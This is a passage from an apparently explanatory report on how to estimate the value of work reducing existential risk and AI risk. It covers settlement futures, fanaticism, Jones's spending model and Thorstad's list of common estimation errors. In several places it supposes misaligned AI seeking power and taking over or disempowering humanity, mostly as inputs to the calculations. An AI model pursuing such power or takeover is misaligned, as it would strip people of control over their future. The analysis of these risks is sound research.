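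Preventing extinction now has a similar problem, because it mostly delays extinction unless the time of perils ends. Ben Millwood, another commenter, points out that people who expect space settlement to make humanity safe should also consider whether it would preserve the settlers' ideas and institutions.

This is a strong reply to people who dismiss trajectory effects but assume a very low post-transition risk, r_l. If AI systems can maintain defences against engineered pandemics for the thousand centuries that an r_l of 0.1% implies, they could probably maintain a constitution too. Humanity could stay safe without its values lasting, for instance if it survives because it is spread across many stars. But anyone who relies on AI-run institutions to justify a low r_l should not assume that all the other effects of safety work fade.

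### Extinction or improvement

The EA Forum, an online forum about effective altruism, held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants debated whether one more person or grant would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. In a footnote to *Discussion Thread* (2025), Tremlett defined "our" to cover all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If an AI killed everyone and built its own civilisation, that would therefore count as survival, and preventing it would count as improving the future.

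Estimates of extinction risk varied widely as a result. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% on the current path, because he thinks AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally and so shouldn't count as survivors. William Kiely ignored the footnote when voting because it changed the question's ordinary meaning so much.

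An estimator can use either definition as long as each benefit counts only once. Suppose takeover has a 20% chance, success is worth 10% of the best feasible future, and takeover is worth 3%. If takeover counts as failure, cutting its probability by one percentage point shifts that probability from a future worth 3% to one worth 10%, a gain of 0.0007. If takeover counts as survival and there are no other risks, S is 100% and F rises from 8.6% to 8.67%, also a gain of 0.0007. Adding the two gains would double the estimated value of the same work.

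#### Whether anyone can improve the future on purpose

Several voters thought that improving the future mattered more but was much harder. *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (Manheim, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. Manheim argues that researchers know the most likely causes of extinction and have some ways to reduce them, but that there is no single way to increase "future value". He thinks most attempts to steer society over centuries would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and that there is very little historical evidence of what works.

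Nick Laing replied with examples of reforms that made later generations better off, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and free HIV treatment. These reforms show that deliberate improvements can last for decades or centuries, but not that they can last for the far longer periods in the largest estimates. Most of them also began by helping people alive at the time, so their effects were easier to check.

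Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, argued that AI could make it possible to shape the future predictably. People could do this by choosing the goals of powerful AI agents, if they understand those goals, the goals are stable, and nothing can compete with the agents. Manheim answered that this is simply AI alignment, which most people would classify as preventing existential risk. Both seem right. John's argument shows that alignment could have a very large trajectory effect, but it offers little support for improving the future in ways that don't depend on alignment.

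People who could shape the future might still disagree about what it should be like. Tremlett felt uneasy about doing more than making sure the future exists, since goals that seemed unobjectionable a century ago often look bad today. Moorhouse describes a disagreement between people who want the future to keep recognisably human values and people who would welcome successors with very different ones. These two groups might disagree about whether a particular programme raises or lowers F. An estimate is easier to defend if it counts only widely shared goals, such as preventing a sadistic dictatorship, which nearly everyone would regard as an improvement.

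#### How neglected the two kinds of work are

MacAskill expects people to put much more effort into survival as they learn about the risks. American officials value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States by 0.1 percentage points is worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. He doesn't think people have a similar unmet desire to, say, make the best use of distant stars. At the symposium, Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for ordinary safety decisions could support such a calculation.

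*The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* estimates that around ten people work specifically on reaching a near-best future. That count depends on a narrow definition. John noted at the symposium that powerful people compete for influence all the time, so anyone who tries to change who holds power will meet plenty of opposition. Influencing who controls the most powerful AI is therefore not a neglected problem, though influencing who gets to settle other galaxies may be.

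Much AI safety work also serves both purposes. One contributor to the debate week thought that activities with mixed purposes had the most leverage over the future, and another thought that few projects clearly served only one purpose. The choice between projects can still matter. Better methods for supervising AI help people stay in charge, while limits on what executives can order AI to do affect who is in charge. Preventing an engineered pandemic mainly raises S.

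#### Why attention shifted

By May 2026, Hutchinson had noticed longtermists shifting their focus from extinction to risks such as extreme concentration of power. She suggested several causes. AI had turned out to understand human aims better than many people feared, so alignment looked more promising. AI progress was too fast for governments to keep up with, but slow enough for ambitious people to see superintelligence coming and plan to control it. The US government also seemed more hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than people had expected. She was unsure how far to change her own priorities, because some of the shift might come from fashion or from the appeal of issues that more people care about.

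MacAskill replied that AI safety was never mainly about whether there would be a long-term future, since an AI that took over would almost certainly settle space itself. He estimated a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 permanently prevents life from Earth reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that some event meaningfully changes the value of civilisation in the long term. He conceded that the chance of a *predictable* change was lower. He also estimated that AI safety received ten to a hundred times as much quality-adjusted money and labour as work to prevent people from using AI to concentrate power.

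At a summit on existential security in February 2026, MacAskill asked participants to rank the priorities for a talented person's work. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, so the survey is weak evidence of what longtermists in general think.

Hutchinson's causes affect the calculation differently. If easier alignment raises S from 80% to 90% and F stays at 10%, the value of halving the remaining risk falls from 0.01 to 0.005, while the value of raising F by half a percentage point increases from 0.004 to 0.0045. Worse government lowers F, which makes survival less valuable. It makes safety work more valuable only if that work can prevent some of the damage.

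## Combining the assumptions into one estimate and testing it

Even with figures for growth, population and risk, an estimator doesn't know which future will happen, so the last step is to average over several. This example uses four futures that could follow if humanity survives this century, and their probabilities are only illustrative.

| Future | Probability given survival | M | Contribution to the average M |
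|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wealth only | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Digital populations on Earth | 15% | 1,000 | 150 |
| Interstellar settlement | 5% | 10⁹ | 50,000,000 |

The average M is about 50 million, and all but three millionths of it comes from the possibility that humanity will settle other stars. If the estimator cuts the probability of settlement from 5% to one in a million, the average falls to about 1,151, and settlement still contributes 1,000 of that, or 87%.

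### From the average to the value of a programme

The estimate needs a separate level of remaining risk per century, r_l, for each future. Suppose this risk stays at 20% if AI changes little, and falls to 4% if the world only becomes richer, 1% with digital populations, and 0.1% with settlement. Each future's value is Mv(1 − r_l)/r_l. To find the expected gain from a programme that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%, multiply each future's value by its probability, add the results, and multiply the total by 0.02.

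| Future | Risk per century, r_l | Value given survival | Contribution to the programme's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 20% | 4v | 0.04v |
| Wealth only | 4% | 48v | 0.3v |
| Digital populations on Earth | 1% | 99,000v | 297v |
| Interstellar settlement | 0.1% | about 10¹² v | about 1 billion v |

The present century adds 0.02v. The programme is therefore worth about 297v without settlement and a billion v with it. Giving the largest future the lowest risk increases its share of the total. Even at a probability of one in a million, it would add 20,000v, which is 98.5% of the total instead of 87%.

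Dropping the settlement row counts those worlds as empty. Moving the 5% to digital populations instead raises the lower figure from 297v to 396v, a small change compared with a billion.

The next step is to subtract the value the future would still have after a failure. If the programme works entirely by preventing AI takeover, and a takeover future is worth 30% as much as a success, both figures fall by 30%. An estimator might want a different percentage for each, because the right one depends almost entirely on what a misaligned AI would do with other stars if the figure includes settlement, and on which minds the AI would run on Earth if it doesn't.

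Finally, suppose the programme makes every later century 1% better or worse. Without settlement, the future given survival is worth about 14,900v, and the chance of survival is now 82%. The trajectory effect is therefore 0.82 × 0.01 × 14,900v, or about 122v in either direction.

| Stage of the estimate | Without settlement | With settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Survival effect, if failure leaves nothing | 297v | 1 billion v |
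| Survival effect, if takeover keeps 30% of the value | 208v | 700 million v |
| The same, with later centuries 1% better | 330v | 1.1 billion v |
| The same, with later centuries 1% worse | 86v | 290 million v |

If the programme made later centuries about 1.7% worse, it would have no net benefit in either column. An improvement that fades by 10% a century would add only about 11v without settlement and 4 million v with it.

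### What the largest future does to a decision

The $1 billion alignment programme described earlier has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it has 1/2,000 of the effect of a two-percentage-point cut in risk. For comparison, Thorstad uses about $100 per life-year as a benchmark for the best global health charities, based on estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The table excludes the trajectory effect and is again based on 30% of the value surviving a takeover.

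| Futures that count | Cost per life-year | How much less effective the programme could be and still match $100 |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation and wealth only | about $10 | 10 times |
| Those and digital populations | about 1 cent | 8,000 times |
| All four | about 4 billionths of a dollar | 28 billion times |

The alignment programme beats the health charities in every row, so a funder who trusts the 1-in-100,000 figure doesn't need to decide whether to count settlement. But nobody has measured that figure. In the first row, a funder who thinks it might be ten times too high has a reason to look for better evidence. In the last row, no realistic evidence about the programme could change the decision, because even a programme that almost certainly does nothing would beat the health charities.

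That is a good reason to be wary of the billion-v figure. Another is that its sign depends on a judgement about lives nobody can describe. If settlement had a 55% chance of being as bad as it could be good, it would contribute about −100 million v to the survival effect, and the 297v from the other futures would be far too small to offset that.

### The premises behind the largest future

In a report for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard breaks a strong version of the time of perils argument into 18 premises. In this version, aligned AI ends the dangerous period.

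| Group | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | 1. Building AI that can plan and understand its strategic position becomes possible and affordable. 2. There are strong incentives to deploy it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Someone deploys misaligned AI that seeks power. 5. Some of these systems permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other risks are significant but don't guarantee extinction before aligned AI arrives. |
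| Aligned AI makes the world safe | 7. It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks. 8. It removes the danger of misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. Bad actors never control it. 11. There are no unknown dangers that it fails to handle. |
| The future is large and good | 12. Aligned AI produces a great deal of value. 13. The lives of humans and their descendants are good. 14. Animals' lives are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter, and their lives are not too bad. 16. Humanity does not meet aliens. |
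| The moral framework | 17. Value adds up across individuals. 18. Future lives get little or no discount. |

The first five premises come from Joe Carlsmith's work on the risk from power-seeking AI. Premise 14 is about animals, which the four futures above leave out. Settlers might take farmed animals with them or spread wildlife to other worlds, and animals could outnumber people there. Bernard thinks AI might soon make cultivated meat much better, but points out that many people prefer food they regard as natural.

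Every premise is controversial, and Bernard thinks it reasonable to give the whole case a low probability. As an illustration, he calculates that if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, a 75% credence in each would give a 0.56% probability that all are true, and a 50% credence would give 0.00038%. But some premises may not be necessary, and several support one another. For example, an AI that could handle every other existential risk could probably also stop a misaligned rival. Splitting a claim into many steps and giving each a modest probability can make almost anything look unlikely, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

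The conjunction also can't go straight into the estimate above, because the first six premises concern the current level of risk, which the 20% already covers, and the last two belong to the total view. That leaves ten premises about safety and the value of the future. If these are independent and each has 75% credence, their conjunction has a probability of 5.6%, so using 5% for settlement is roughly equivalent to having 75% confidence in each premise. With 50% credence in each, the probability is 0.1%, and with 25%, it is about one in a million.

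Supporters of the argument can reply that it works even if its premises are probably false. Rethink Priorities accepts that a 10% chance of so large a future could still give AI safety a much higher expected value than other causes. By the arithmetic above, even a one-in-a-million chance is enough. Bernard argues that anyone who relies on this reply has to be comfortable basing decisions on probabilities below 1%, and at some point may need a principle that most people find hard to accept.

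### Fanaticism and the alternatives

That principle, *fanaticism*, holds that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a mild version of the choice, in which one charity saves a life for certain and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and many people would choose it. Far fewer would choose a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion people over saving a hundred for certain, although the gamble's expected value is also ten times higher.

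*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story about a dying person to show that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. God gives the person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with 99.9% probability, and then keeps offering ten times as many years for a 0.1% cut in the probability. Each trade looks excellent. The person accepts 50,000 of them, ends up with a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

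There are only three possible responses to this problem. On *reckless* theories, which are fanatical in the sense above, every trade is worth taking. On *timid* theories, at least one trade is not worth taking, however large the prize offered for a tiny loss of probability. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

Estimators who want to avoid recklessness can put an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point a better future counts for hardly any more. They can also give extra weight to bad outcomes, as risk-averse people do, or ignore very small probabilities. The table applies one version of each method to the settlement future. The upper limit is a million v. The risk-averse rule squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, and treats each future as if it were certain to have its average value. The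 last rule ignores the best and worst outcomes whose combined probability is below one in 10,000 at each end.

| Rule | What settlement adds at 5% | What it adds at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 billion v | 20,000v |
| Value limited to a million v | 1,000v | 0.02v |
| Squared probabilities | 81 million v | 0.03v |
| Ignoring the extreme outcomes | about 1 billion v | 0 |

The other three futures add 297v under expected value. At a probability of 5%, settlement therefore dominates the estimate under all four rules, so rejecting fanaticism isn't enough to justify leaving settlement out. At one in a million, it dominates only under expected value. An estimator should therefore put more effort into deciding whether the probability is nearer 5% or one in a million than into choosing among the rules.

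Squaring the probabilities doesn't solve the problem if outcomes can be large enough. If the settlement future were 10,000 times larger, its contribution would rise from 0.03v to about 320v. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that this kind of risk weighting remains reckless unless there is also an upper limit on how much outcomes can count.

An upper limit can make the value of saving humanity depend on things nobody can affect, because those things can bring a future close to the limit. If distant galaxies already contained a million v of happy lives, the limit in the table would make saving humanity worthless. Beckstead and Thomas find it strange that the importance of helping people here could depend so much on events in places we will never reach.

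A rule that ignores small probabilities has to specify which probabilities to compare with the threshold. Any outcome is improbable if described in enough detail, so the rule in the table sets aside the extremes of the whole range instead of single outcomes. If a funder instead compared the threshold with the chance that a programme makes any difference, the $1 billion alignment programme would be assigned no value, because its chance of 1 in 100,000 is below the threshold of 1 in 10,000. Yet 2,000 such programmes would together cut extinction risk by two percentage points, and a funder who dismissed each of them separately would lose the whole benefit.

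Accepting recklessness also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any guaranteed finite one. An estimator who applied such a theory consistently would have to stop comparing how many galaxies might be settled and look instead for the most likely route to an infinite future.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the drawbacks of accepting fanaticism are worse than those of rejecting it. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of creating infinitely many future lives, and argues that the fanatical choice, taking the tiny chance, is more defensible than it looks. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that reasonable people can differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, but that the most comprehensive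 forms of both fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

Given this disagreement, it makes sense to report the estimate with and without the largest future, along with the probability given to that future. If the same programme comes out best in both versions, the funder can go ahead with it. If it comes out best only when the largest future is included, the funder is relying on either a contested view about small probabilities or a few very uncertain premises, and ought to know which of the two it is.

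### A case that needs no growth

Some spending on AI safety is justified even if none of the large futures count. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what people alive today should pay only for their own safety. American officials value preventing one death at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

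How much of this a country should spend depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. Half of that risk can't be removed by any amount of spending, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

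Changing one input at a time gives a lower figure in most cases, but never below 5%:

| Change to the main example | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Preventing a death is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
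| One future generation, as large as today's, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including risks between zero and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. The average best level was 8.1% of GDP. The best level was between zero and 1% in very few runs, so the practical question is whether safety spending works well enough to be worth starting.

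A short calculation shows when spending to reduce AI risk is worthwhile. Ten years from now, the average American's remaining life will be worth about 120 years of consumption. If the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed, removing that half is worth 0.6 years of GDP (120 × 0.005). Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and ten years are available, so the relevant number is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. Spending is worthwhile if this number is above 1. If safety work were five times less effective, the number would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Spending nothing would also be best if the risk were only 0.1%.

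For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it infected or threatened, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure but that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

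The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody knows how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove. The result also doesn't show how safety spending compares with other causes, which is what a donor needs to know. A value of $10 million per life is about $250,000 per life-year, while the health charities need only about $100 to add a life-year. A safety programme could therefore be a sensible use of American taxes and still do 2,500 times less good per dollar than the best charities. Jones gives governments a strong case for spending far more, but donors choosing between causes still need an estimate of what follows survival.

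### Common errors and how to find them

Thorstad identifies three mistakes in published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. Since researchers overlooked at least three important factors, he suspects they have missed others too. Three more errors are specific to growth. Every number can look reasonable on its own despite any of these six errors, so the best way to find them is to change an input or compare two inputs.

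#### Cumulative risk

Bostrom calculated that if a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. The risk in every century must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long.

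If a programme instead reduces this century's risk by the same millionth of a percentage point, and later centuries each carry a 20% risk, it saves the equivalent of about 50 lives. Readers can find this error by checking what risk the estimator assigns to later centuries. If there isn't one, the estimate probably treats surviving this century as surviving forever.

Very low risk over a long period also requires cooperation between generations who can't monitor or punish one another. An estimate that assumes such low risk should include a reason why people a thousand centuries from now would avoid taking chances.

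#### Background risk

Preventing one kind of catastrophe is worth less if another may soon follow. Thorstad illustrates this with an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which $250 billion of biosecurity spending cuts the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. In the most favourable case, the spending saves life-years at 12.5 cents each. With a total existential risk of 20% a century, the cost per life-year rises to $50. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, above the $100 benchmark.

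The test is to add another risk and see whether the estimate falls. In the worked estimate, an extra 10% risk in every later century would cut the value from 297v to about 24v. If an estimate of the value of AI safety barely changes when the estimator adds a serious risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics, the estimate omits those risks.

#### Population dynamics

Optimistic models of settlement can use the number of people a place could support as an estimate of how many are likely to live there. Thorstad shows this with Tarsney's model, in which settlers never stop to build up a colony. If each new colony instead takes 1,000 years to become crowded enough for people to want to leave, and the next star is five light-years away, settlement advances at only about a 200th of the speed of light.

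That makes settlement 20 times slower, and since the settled region grows in three dimensions, its population at any given time is 8,000 times smaller. The highest risk at which Tarsney's long-term option still beats the health programmes falls from about 1.3% a century to 0.145%. Any estimate that derives a population from energy, land or the number of stars needs an explanation of who would create those people, whether human or digital, and why.

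#### Growth counted twice

Under log utility, a thousandfold rise in output gives an M of 1,000 if it all goes to supporting more people, or about 2.15 if it all goes to making today's people richer. A hundred times as many people, each ten times richer, would give about 138. Multiplying 1,000 by 2.15 counts the same output twice, because supporting a thousand times as many people, each a thousand times richer, would take a millionfold rise in output.

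An estimator can easily check for this error by multiplying the number of people by consumption per person and comparing the result with total output. Digital minds may need much less than people do, so the estimator has to state the resources each one uses. The estimator also has to avoid counting longer lives twice, since a population figure may already include the extra people who are alive because lives are longer.

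#### Assumptions that cannot hold together

Thorstad criticises models that estimate the level of risk and the length of the future separately, because a riskier future is also a shorter one.

The worked estimate has a conflict of this kind. It sets M at 10⁹ for the settlement future as soon as this century ends. But settlers expanding at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people per star, would need about 660,000 years to reach a billion times today's population. With a risk of 0.1% a century, the chance of lasting that long is about 0.14%. In Tarsney's model, where the population grows as the settlers advance, the same two-point cut in risk is worth 414 million v if settlement is certain. If settlement has a 5% probability, the cut is worth 21 million v, about a fiftieth of the original estimate of a billion v.

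With the slower settlement from the previous check, it falls again, to about 2,600v. Settlement would still be worth almost nine times as much as the other three futures combined, down from more than three million times before these two corrections.

Digital minds could restore the original figure. If Bostrom is right that one star can support 10²⁵ of them, then even with a 10% chance that they have experiences and half a human's welfare each, an M of 10⁹ would take less than 1/50,000 of a single star's capacity. But because that future wouldn't require settling other stars, the 5% chance of interstellar travel has little bearing on its probability, which should be based on the arguments about digital minds and the use of the Sun's energy.

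One can find such clashes by describing each future as a timeline, with population, output and risk at several dates, and checking that each stage could lead to the next. The first estimates to check this way are those that take their growth path from one paper and their remaining risk from another.

#### Growth that would have come anyway

Safety work should get credit only for the difference it makes. In the worked estimate without settlement, the future given survival is worth about 14,900v, and humanity already has an 80% chance of reaching it. A programme that raises the chance to 82% is therefore worth 297v, before subtracting any value that would remain after failure. Crediting the programme with the whole future because it "makes a safe transition possible" would overstate its value fiftyfold.

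Other people's work matters in the same way. Suppose this century's 20% risk is spread evenly over the next 20 years, and a new technique removes a tenth of the risk while the technique is in use. If another laboratory would have found the technique two years later, the first programme prevents only about 0.2 percentage points of risk and is worth about 30v.

A safety programme might also bring growth forward, for example by giving a government enough confidence to allow a new system two years sooner. If the transition leads to M = 1,000, that adds at most two years of the richer world, worth about 16v at an 80% chance of survival. An estimator can catch this error by describing the future without the programme in as much detail as the future with it, including the year growth begins in each.
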